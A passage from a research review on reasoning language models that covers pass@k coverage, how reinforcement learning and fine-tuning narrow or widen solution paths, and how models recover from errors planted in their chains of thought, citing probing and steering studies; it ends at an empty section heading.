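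In a second experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the whole outcome distribution from the activations at a single token. They scored it with the same divergence that *Thought Anchors* uses, for which lower is better. The probe scored 0.11 on Llama's own activations, and a probe on Gemma-2 2B's activations for the same text scored 0.19. Always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85, and treating all answers as equally likely scored 1.53. If the true split between two answers is 70–30, a prediction of 47–53 would score about 0.11 and one of 40–60 about 0.18.

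Most of the information was therefore in the text, where another model could use it. Llama's activations may hold extra information about where its chain is heading, but Gemma is smaller and may represent the text less well. The researchers also tested the probes on held-out tokens, apparently from the same chains used in training. Neighboring tokens usually have similar outcome distributions, so low losses do not show that the probes would work on a new question.

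The steering analysis covers four questions and the probing analysis ten, all with one 3-billion-parameter model. The book example suggests that steering can produce an answer while continuations still reach it, but fails once they rarely do. The probing result shows that outcome probabilities can be read from the activations, but not that the model compares the possible answers.

### Traces of a path the model did not take

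In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for unused answers before the output begins. They trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture to find paths through graphs. Each graph had two correct paths from start to goal and a decoy path, and these paths shared no intermediate nodes. When a model answered correctly, they tested whether its activations on the prompt contained more information about the correct path it had not given than about the decoy.

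They used a separate neural network to compress the activations into one of a limited number of codes, Z, and did the same for each path. The mutual information between two codes measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(Z; Z′) = Σ p(z, z′) log[p(z, z′) / (p(z) p(z′))]

The researchers then divided the figure for the unused correct path by the figure for the decoy, so a ratio above 1 means the figure was higher for the unused path. Some models were trained to predict one token at a time, and others to predict several at once.

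| Training | Short paths, ratio | Short paths, accuracy | Long paths, ratio | Long paths, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The activations carry traces of the unused path, especially on easy problems. These traces may be a by-product of working out which nodes connect to the goal, since both correct paths do. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution that only relative values are meaningful, and a ratio can be large because the decoy's value is tiny. They took the measurement before the model wrote its first step, so it doesn't show whether the model could change paths later. The models were specialized and had no chain of thought, so the result shows that a network can represent alternatives but is weaker evidence that reasoning models do.

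### Counting fresh attempts

Most research on lost alternatives uses restarts. Its standard measure is coverage, or pass@k: the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k independent attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. Two imaginary models on a test of two problems show why the measure can reverse a ranking:

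| Model | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| Narrow | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The narrow model is six times as accurate on a single attempt, but however often it tries, it never solves the second problem.

In practice, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

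where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. With 2 correct out of 10, the estimate for k = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

A high score can also come from luck. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that making many attempts produces accidental successes when there are few possible answers. On a four-option question, pure guessing reaches a pass@16 of 99%.

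Each attempt in pass@k starts from the question alone, so the metric shows what a model can reach by starting over but doesn't directly measure what it can still reach partway through a chain of reasoning.

### Training on one path at each fork

Training that improves a model's first attempt often lowers its coverage. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this loss to training data. The worked solutions used for fine-tuning usually show one successful path without explaining why the writer chose it over others. A model trained on them has to pick a path at each fork without having learned a reason for the choice.

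Researchers gave models lists of equations that formed two chains of variables from a common start, only one of which led to the target variable. A forward solution began at the start, so its first step required choosing between the chains. A reverse solution began at the target and substituted backwards, which required no such choice. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B for 16 rounds on 6,400 examples of either forward or reverse solutions.

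With reverse solutions, pass@k quickly became almost perfect and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. The models also became highly confident in their first step whether or not it was correct, and just reordering the equations could change which chain they chose.

Reverse solutions differ from forward ones in more than the missing choice, so the researchers added a control. They kept the forward order but began each solution with a line listing the variables the target depended on and naming the chain to follow. After 16 rounds, pass@32 was 100% for both models, and pass@1 was 93% for Qwen and 80% for EvoLM. This is good evidence that the unexplained choice caused the loss. But the added line also spares the model much of the search, so it makes the problem easier as well as explaining the choice.

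How the styles were distributed across problems also mattered. The researchers trained models on school mathematics solutions, half in prose and half in code. Coverage at large k eventually fell sharply when each problem appeared in only one style, but only slightly when each appeared in both. The overall balance was the same, but in the first case the models learned to associate particular problems with one style.

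The first word can similarly affect how reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solve a problem. Starting with "Okay" tended to produce long reasoning with checks, while "To" produced a shorter, more direct solution. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 116 by default but correctly answered 146 when it had to start with "Okay". More checking did not always help. Asked for the capital of Greece, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered Athens when it started with "The", but its reasoning after "Okay" led it to answer Thessaloniki.

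Nguyen and colleagues used this sensitivity to recover lost coverage. For each attempt, they picked the first token at random from the eight most likely and let the model continue normally. Late in training, this achieved much higher coverage on school mathematics than ordinary sampling did. They conclude that fine-tuning had suppressed the alternative strategies without erasing them.

The first token may matter less than this suggests. By the last checkpoint, raising the temperature worked almost as well as varying the first token. Qwen's pass@32 was 87% with varied first tokens and 86% at a temperature of 1.3; EvoLM's was 70% with either method. Varying the first token had a clear advantage only earlier in training. Both methods show that other solutions are available on a restart, but they don't test whether a chain that has begun with one strategy can abandon it.

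A model can instead learn from failed paths. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on whole search trees, including dead ends, so that it wrote out several possible steps at each point and explored them separately. The resulting model solved every problem in the Game of 24, which asks players to make 24 from four numbers, while the same model trained on single solutions solved 17%. On school mathematics, the gain was smaller, from 55.8% to 61.6%. The alternatives remain open because the software keeps separate branches, so the result does not show that a model can turn back within a single chain of reasoning.

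### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range?

The largest dispute about coverage concerns reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

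Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely but does not create new ones. The base models do not seem to have succeeded by luck. The researchers read the base model's reasoning chains for the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one chain with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems.

Their evidence that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning is weaker. It relies on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text of T tokens is to a model:

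perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

The trained model's chains were quite predictable under the base model, as measured by perplexity. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide an unlikely token that sends the chain toward a different answer. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never write it. The comparison also used just two competition problems.

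There is a plain reason why reinforcement learning might fail to reach new solutions. Many methods sample a group of attempts at each problem and adjust the model according to each attempt's advantage, meaning how far its reward r lies above or below the group average:

advantage = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation + a small constant)

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is zero and so is every advantage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, eight attempts will all fail about 92% of the time.

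To get around this, they trained each model in three rounds. In each round, they found the problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's written solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This substantial gain is consistent with the earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that learning from a stronger model's solutions can extend coverage.

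Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes also increases coverage. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), it raised pass@256 on 90 competition problems by 2.2 points (two problems) for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.9 points for Qwen3-0.6B.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems and found that pass@1024 could rise or fall. Most often, pass@1 (accuracy on a single attempt) rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 by 17 points to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of change on one programming test.

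They also compared the strategies the model used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers had used. On one programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

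Such a strategy may not be new, because even if the base model used it 5% of the time, 44% of samples this small would not include it. Higher coverage does not prove that a strategy is new either. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, pass@1024 for that problem rises from 10% to 64%, even though the base model could already find the solution. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that shifting preferences among existing strategies can either broaden or narrow coverage.

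Two papers from November 2026 help explain the mixed results. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds that models keep relying on features from the base model, so they improve mostly on easy problems. Learning on hard problems can extend coverage, but the model then forgets how to solve some easy ones, which can hide the gain on subjects that dominate the training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that a basic form of reinforcement learning can make coverage exponentially worse than the base model's, even with a penalty for drifting from that model.

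Length limits also complicate the comparison, because a model that runs out of tokens gets no credit for a problem it might have solved. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. This test can still overcount new knowledge, since a model with a 10% chance of success would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. Even so, the paper's subtitle sums up the benefits as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

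Yue and colleagues were right that better first attempts often come with lower coverage, but whether coverage falls or rises depends on the base model, the training problems and the test. It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning creates new solutions, because no finite number of failed attempts can show that the base model would never have found them.

### A new opening or a change of course

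A loss of coverage can have two causes: the model may no longer start certain solutions, or it may no longer be able to finish them. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated the two with Countdown, a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A computer can list every solution, and the researchers grouped solutions by their first number and operation, which they call the entrance. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, one group begins "4 ×". The chance of solving a problem through entrance b is

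P(solve through b) = P(choose b) × P(finish | b)

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 problems. Between training steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that the model found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The untrained model found only 9.7%, largely because fewer than 3% of its answers had a valid format, so training first widened the range of solutions it found and then narrowed it.

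For openings that the trained model rarely chose, it completed a solution of the required kind 1.8% of the time. When the researchers supplied just the opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", this rose to 21.2%, compared with 11.3% at step 50. The model had become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them. In a second training run, supplying the opening raised completion from 10.4% to 18.8%.

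The result shows that the model can use "4 ×" when given that opening, but not that it would switch to "4 ×" after starting with "5 −". Testing that would mean continuing chains that had already begun with "5 −" and counting how many switched.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 competition problems to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Starting every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%. The researchers then let the base model write but, throughout the chain, substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

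The paper's title calls these "a few decisions", but the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so replacing 4% of tokens means roughly 250 replacements per answer. In a set of successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary wording changes, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its accuracy to 4.5%.

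With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while the combination solved 67.5%. The combination's lead was statistically significant over the trained model but not over the base model. The result shows that the base model can often continue to a right answer after outside changes to its text. It does not show that the base model could have changed course by itself, because the trained model was choosing tokens for it throughout. Zhang and colleagues say the result does not prove that training created new reasoning paths.

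To test whether a model can recover from a chain that has already gone wrong, researchers need to have it continue from that chain's own prefix. In the book-price example, Zur and colleagues collected 500 fresh chains that ended in the correct answer, a 3% profit. The model could therefore reach this answer when it started over, but it rarely did so once the original chain contained the word "loss", even with steering.

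## Recovery from errors planted in the reasoning

To get a flawed chain of thought, researchers usually insert a wrong or useless passage into one. They leave out the marker that ends the reasoning so that the model can keep writing and possibly recover, which it could not do if it were forced to answer immediately. They then compare its accuracy with that of undisturbed runs on the same questions.

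Planted errors are easier to study than natural ones. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that it is difficult to detect, or even define, where a natural chain goes wrong. Researchers who plant an error know its location and content, and can give the same error to every model or move it along the chain. Planting errors also resembles some real situations. Jia and Mu list tool outputs, retrieved documents and edited reasoning as ways a wrong step can enter a model's chain without the model having written it.

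Planting can also show whether a model fails to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and calculated

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

One model left "The answer is 3" uncorrected when it appeared as the model's own reply to 1 + 1, but corrected it when it appeared in the user's message. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, this blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that they failed to correct many errors in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message. Tsui links this to training data, because words such as "Wait" and "However" are rare in ordinary training examples and common in those written by reasoning models. But an error in the user's message also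 lets the model solve the problem in a fresh reply, and Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate this effect from the effect of who made the error.

### Recognizing a bad passage and recovering from it

Yang and colleagues tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming questions. They began the model's reasoning with one of four kinds of unhelpful thought:

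- Uninformative thoughts were handwritten rambling with no content specific to the problem.
- Irrelevant thoughts solved an entirely different question.
- Misdirecting thoughts solved a slightly altered version of the question, such as finding p(6) for one polynomial instead of p(8) for another.
- Incorrect thoughts tackled the right question but reached a wrong answer. They came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes.

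The researchers first asked the models whether each thought was useful. Most models did well, and the large ones recognized irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. They had serious trouble only with incorrect thoughts, and were worse at judging these than at solving the same questions themselves.

When the models' own reasoning began with the same thoughts, accuracy fell for every kind of thought, with a loss of 92% of the original accuracy in the worst case. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, although they were among the easiest to recognize. The comparison somewhat favors recognition, because the instructions for that task told the model what to look for, such as whether the thought addressed a different question, while a model in the middle of its reasoning gets no such hint.

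When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model scored about 1.3 times as high as the largest. Larger models also did no better, or did worse, in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. They read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that it had continued with the irrelevant topic in 28. In 29 of the 30, its reasoning included at least one check, but only of a detail within the wrong problem.

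The full-length thoughts are a hard test because they end with a final answer, and a model that has just read a finished solution is unlikely to start again. Jia and Mu saw an extreme form of this in Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases when they planted a confident statement of a wrong answer in school mathematics problems.

### Later models and a gentler test

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, ran a similar test on 15 open-weight models, including Qwen3 and QwQ-32B. They gave each model the start of a chain of reasoning that had led it to the right answer, followed by the first fifth of its own reasoning about a different question. On problems that every model could otherwise solve in all eight attempts, average accuracy fell to 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in programming (14 models).

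Models that were better at mathematics did not reliably recover more often. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics benchmark scores but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. Larger Qwen3 models recovered less often, at 85.9% for the model with 8 billion parameters and 71.8% for the one with 32 billion, which fits the pattern that Yang and colleagues found. That pattern did not hold among the R1 models based on Qwen, where the smallest recovered least often.

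Training explains part of the difference. Li and Goyal trained small models only on correct solutions from three teacher models, and those trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less often than the others. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 points. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it exposes a model to failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them.

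Distractions did the most harm when inserted at the very start of the reasoning, although models usually spend their first lines restating the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original chain and inserted the distraction after it, average recovery exceeded 83.5% in all but two models. Yang and colleagues always inserted thoughts at the start, so they tested models where the models are weakest.

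In a later study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reached a much more favorable conclusion. They took correct chains from nine open-weight models and intervened at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. In most conditions they altered only the latest step, for example by adding a false calculation, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They ran eight continuations from each altered chain and counted a problem as recovered if at least five were right. Recovery was close to complete for most models, though weaker after early interventions and in the smallest model. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row.

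These results are compatible with the earlier ones because Von Recum and colleagues ran a gentler test. They left most of a sound chain in place and used only problems that all nine models had solved. Their threshold also hides partial damage, since a problem that drops from eight correct continuations to five still counts as recovered. EXAONE-Deep-32B appears in both studies. In the gentler test, only the start of an unrelated chain of thought clearly disrupted it, and the same kind of passage had derailed it in the earlier study.

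Recovery depended mostly on which model continued the disturbed chain. When QwQ-32B took over from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered 97.1% of the time. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, it recovered 67.1% of the time, hardly more than the 65.3% on its own chains. For eight of the nine models, repairing a wrong step made the chain 9% to 32% longer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as before, but it also did so after a harmless added step, so the error was not the cause.

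The newest models in these studies date from 2025. Commercial reasoning models remain largely untested in this way because, as Yang and colleagues note, their developers do not let users write into the chain of thought.

### Ignored, corrected or carried forward

A model that gets the right answer after a planted error need not have noticed the error. Jia and Mu therefore sorted continuations into three outcomes. In one of their examples, someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the planted step changes the 3 to 7:

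- In a silent bypass, the model concludes that there are 8 apples, as if the planted step were not there.
- In an open correction, it writes that the problem says 3, not 7, and then gives 8.
- If it carries the error forward, it answers 12.

The Gemma 2 9B experiment described earlier changed a step one quarter, one half or three quarters of the way through the chain. The tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and a collection of harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

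| Task | Normal accuracy | Silent bypass | Open correction | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On easy problems, Gemma almost never mentioned the planted step. Within MMLU, where the questions share a format, Gemma also carried the error forward more often on harder subjects. It did so in 7.5% of continuations on high-school psychology and 52.2% on college mathematics.

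The size of the error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number misled Gemma about as often as doubling it, both in school mathematics problems (6.1% and 5.9%) and on a harder arithmetic task (68.1% and 66.4%). If Gemma had been checking whether numbers looked plausible, it should have caught the larger errors more often.

The labels don't reliably distinguish bypass from open correction. Another language model assigned them, and the share of bypasses among the right answers ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. Two people independently labeled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4%. Of 119 cases originally labeled open correction, they judged 86 to be bypasses because the tested model had never engaged with the planted claim. The true rates of open correction are therefore probably well below those in the table.

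The carried-forward rates are more reliable, except on BIG-Bench Hard. In a small random sample, the annotators found that Gemma had carried the error forward in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. Automatic scoring had marked some right answers wrong when they were words or option letters. The corrected rate is still higher than on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (none in the sample).

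A wrong answer after a planted error could also be a coincidence, so Jia and Mu checked whether the model reused the planted content. They took the tokens that appeared in the planted step but not in the original and measured what share reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, the share was 37.6% when the model carried the error forward and 27.4% when it bypassed the error. The shares were 3.8% and 1.9% on MMLU, and 1.7% and 0.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. The differences are all in the expected direction, but they are small, and a model can repeat a word without relying on it. A stricter check would be to work out the wrong answer that the planted step implies, such as 12 apples, and count how often the model gives exactly that answer.

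Errors planted early did more harm than late ones, as in the other studies. Gemma carried forward 33.5% of errors planted in the first quarter of the chain and 22.5% of those planted in the last quarter, partly because more steps come after an early error and can build on it.

The distilled R1 model in the same study carried errors forward only 3% to 17% of the time, depending on the task. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of self-checking learned in training. But they planted these errors in the explanation the model writes after its chain of thought, when it has normally worked out the answer, so the low rates may be weak evidence about recovery during the reasoning itself.

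### Right answers after uncorrected reasoning

A reasoning model writes a reply to the user after its chain of thought, which gives it a second chance to correct a mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the conclusion of the reasoning with the answer in the reply. GPT-5 wrote the first lines of a solution, ending with an arithmetic mistake, and the tested model continued from there.

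In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The text planted in the reasoning contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter R1 model then subtracted 6 from 16 and ended its reasoning at $20. In its reply, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning the discrepancy.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. On GSM8K, three R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters did it in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error openly in their reasoning in fewer than 6%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, their hidden rate was 41% to 59%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly more often, on 42.7% of the GSM8K problems and 81.9% of the MATH-500 problems. Its hidden rate on GSM8K was 20.1%.

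The models may have ignored the spoiled reasoning and solved the problem again in the reply. Phan and colleagues tried several variations on GSM8K to rule this out. The table gives the share of problems on which the reasoning was wrong but the reply was right.

| Variation | Qwen3-4B | R1, 8B | R1, 14B | R1, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| New problems with changed numbers and names | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
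| Question hidden | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Reply must begin "Based on my thinking above," | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Reasoning stopped right after the error | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |

The new problems make it unlikely that the models had memorized the answers. The other controls are less convincing. When the question was hidden, the planted text still said that Janet ate three eggs and baked with four, so the model could add them again. Every model gave fewer right answers when told to build on its reasoning, as one would expect if many right answers had come from not building on it.

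The last row is the strongest evidence for the objection. When the reasoning stopped at the error, the models still gave the right answer in 67% to 81% of cases, so they could solve most of these problems in the reply itself. Phan and colleagues take this as even stronger self-correction. A simpler reading is that the models solve the problem again in the reply, and a shorter stretch of wrong reasoning before it misleads them less.

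### Steering the critique signal

Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of error detection in the activations. They averaged the activations over the reply in runs with a hidden correction and in ordinary correct runs, and called the difference between the two averages a critique vector. In R1-32B the vector corresponded to words such as "Wait" and "however", and in Qwen3-4B to "wrongly" and "Nope".

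A probe trained on the same contrast separated recovered runs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but it may have been responding to the spoiled reasoning before the reply. Phan and colleagues therefore applied it to runs in which the model had not recovered, and it still classified about two thirds of them as recoveries. They compare this with the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary runs are a fairer comparison, and the probe almost never classified those as recoveries, so much of its signal does seem to come from the spoiled text. A second probe separated recovered from unrecovered runs well, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. It also used activations from the reply, where a recovered answer contradicts the reasoning and an unrecovered one repeats it. The probe may therefore have detected that contradiction after the model had written it, rather than whatever caused the model to recover.

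Steering gives better evidence that the vector matters. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also raised each model's overall accuracy by about 2 points on ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in solutions they did not write. A vector made from the word "wrong" had no consistent effect on that test.

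These results show that the vector influences how critically a model treats a solution, but not that it carries a silent correction, because a model steered towards "Wait" may simply check its work more in writing. The gains on ordinary problems were small and not universal. The largest gain on GSM8K was for Qwen3-4B, which rose from 57.7% to 62.9%, but the same paper elsewhere gives the model's normal accuracy on that test as about 96%, so the gain is hard to interpret.

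Jia and Mu had less success when they tried to change whether Gemma followed an error. Steering along a single direction never made the model follow an error it had bypassed. Steering along a combination of eight directions, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had carried the error forward.

### Recovered from the error, or never used it?

If a model answers correctly after an error is planted in its reasoning, it may have followed the wrong step and later abandoned it, or the step may never have affected the answer. In the second case, a monitor that flagged the step would raise a false alarm.

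Forced answers can help show whether a model recovered from a planted error or never used it. In the duck problem, an experimenter could force an answer just before the planted sum, just after it and at several later points. If the answer goes from $18 to $20 and back to $18, the model used the planted sum and then recovered. If it stays at $18, the model probably never used the sum. This test works only if the model can finish the calculation without further writing.

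Another approach is to make the planted step the only source of the information. If the question were hidden and the chain altered to read "she uses 6 eggs", without mentioning the three and the four, the model could not add them again. An answer of $18 would then have to come from memory or a lucky guess. The planted error must also be one that would change the answer if the model followed it. One of Jia and Mu's examples fails this test. The planted step says that "not true" is true, and the model then correctly evaluates "not true and false" as false. Following the planted claim would have given the same answer, because "true and false" is also false.

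The text after the error can show whether the model reacted to it. Von Recum and colleagues counted expressions of doubt in the 20 sentences after each intervention. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after most interventions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in chains that went on to the right answer, so it may help recovery but does not guarantee it. To detect a reaction the text doesn't show, a researcher could block later tokens from drawing on the planted step, as Bogdan and colleagues did with ordinary sentences, and if nothing changes, the model was not using the step.

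### How planted errors differ from a model's own

Inserted sentences may not fit their context, and their style alone can also lower accuracy. When Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the chain up to a certain point without changing its content, accuracy fell more consistently than with any of their planted errors. The paraphrases had removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same assured tone, often writing much less. A fall in accuracy after a planted error may therefore be partly due to the wording, so experiments need a correct passage in the same style as a control. It would also help to know whether the model recognizes the planted text as foreign. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tests this by warning models that someone may edit their reasoning and asking them to report whether anyone has.

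The more basic difference is that researchers usually plant mistakes in problems the model can solve, and some are mistakes it would hardly ever make, such as 3 + 4 = 6. A model's own errors tend to occur where it lacks knowledge or skill, which also makes them hard for it to notice. When the R1 models tested by Phan and colleagues reasoned to a wrong conclusion on GSM8K without any interference, their final replies were right only about 7% to 11% of the time. (The paper gives lower rates because it divides by all problems, including those on which the reasoning was right.) Tsui likewise found that models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made and left uncorrected, even when the errors appeared in a user's message.

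## Recovery from the model's own errors

Researchers who study a model's own errors usually do not know where in the reasoning chain the errors occur. They can still stop a chain partway, see what answer it would lead to from there, and count how often answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

### Regenerating the end of a chain

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, sampled up to 128 chains per problem from five open-weight reasoning models. They kept the first 75% of each chain, had the model rewrite the rest, and checked whether it reached the same answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers that recurred, then of wrong answers. It includes only problems on which the model had given at least one right and one wrong answer. The first column covers a set of science questions, and the others cover mathematics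 competitions.

| Model | FrontierScience-Olympiad | HMMT 2026 | AIME 2025 | Brumo 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 / 22 | 88 / 48 | 96 / 62 | 84 / 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55 / 14 | 78 / 30 | 88 / 43 | 83 / 39 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 51 / 25 | 80 / 40 | 75 / 38 | 76 / 15 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45 / 38 | 79 / 50 | 70 / 43 | 81 / 55 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56 / 26 | 75 / 32 | 77 / 26 | 76 / 24 |

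Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 cases. In 17, fewer than half of the wrong answers recurred, even though the model continued from the first three quarters of the chain that had produced them. Most wrong answers were therefore not yet settled at that point.

This does not mean that the models were correcting themselves. Regenerated answers were right about as often as the originals, with a slightly lower average in 13 cases and a higher one in seven. The design almost guarantees this. If a share s of the continuations from a prefix end in the right answer, then

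P(first ending right, second wrong) = s(1 − s) = P(first ending wrong, second right)

so changes in the two directions cancel out on average. (This is exact if the cut comes at a fixed token. A cut at 75% of the length depends slightly on how the original chain ended.) Suppose that 50 of 100 chains on one problem end right, and that 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones recur. Ten right answers turn wrong, so about ten wrong ones must turn right. Twenty of the other wrong answers recur, and the last 20 give way to different wrong answers. Only a fifth of the wrong chains have come right, though three fifths have changed their answer.

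Wrong answers may also recur less often simply because there are more of them. If a model answers correctly 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 70 wrong answers, the right answer will recur 30% of the time and each wrong one 1% of the time, even if the prefix has no influence.

The effect of the prefix is clearer when its length varies. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, 17.1% of wrong answers recurred when the model kept the first quarter of the chain, 28.6% when it kept half and 42.6% when it kept three quarters. Recurrence of right answers rose less, from 73.0% to 87.8%. The model gradually becomes less likely to abandon a wrong answer as it keeps more of the chain. On the science questions, recurrence of wrong answers rose only from 5.9% to 14.0%. Those figures may be too low, because each model judged for itself whether two answers were equivalent. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged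 equivalence, 9% to 17% of the correctness labels on these questions changed.

Iwase and colleagues use recurrence to weight votes among many chains. In 15 of the 20 cases, recurrence separated right chains from wrong ones better than any rival measure, including the models' self-reported confidence. The weighted vote typically matched the best accuracy of ordinary majority voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens. They also prove that, on questions with two possible answers, weighting can let a minority right answer win if right answers recur more often than wrong ones. The symmetry above rules this out for a cut at a fixed token, because the more common of two answers then always recurs more. In practice, the method benefits from many different wrong answers.

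### Right answers lost along the way

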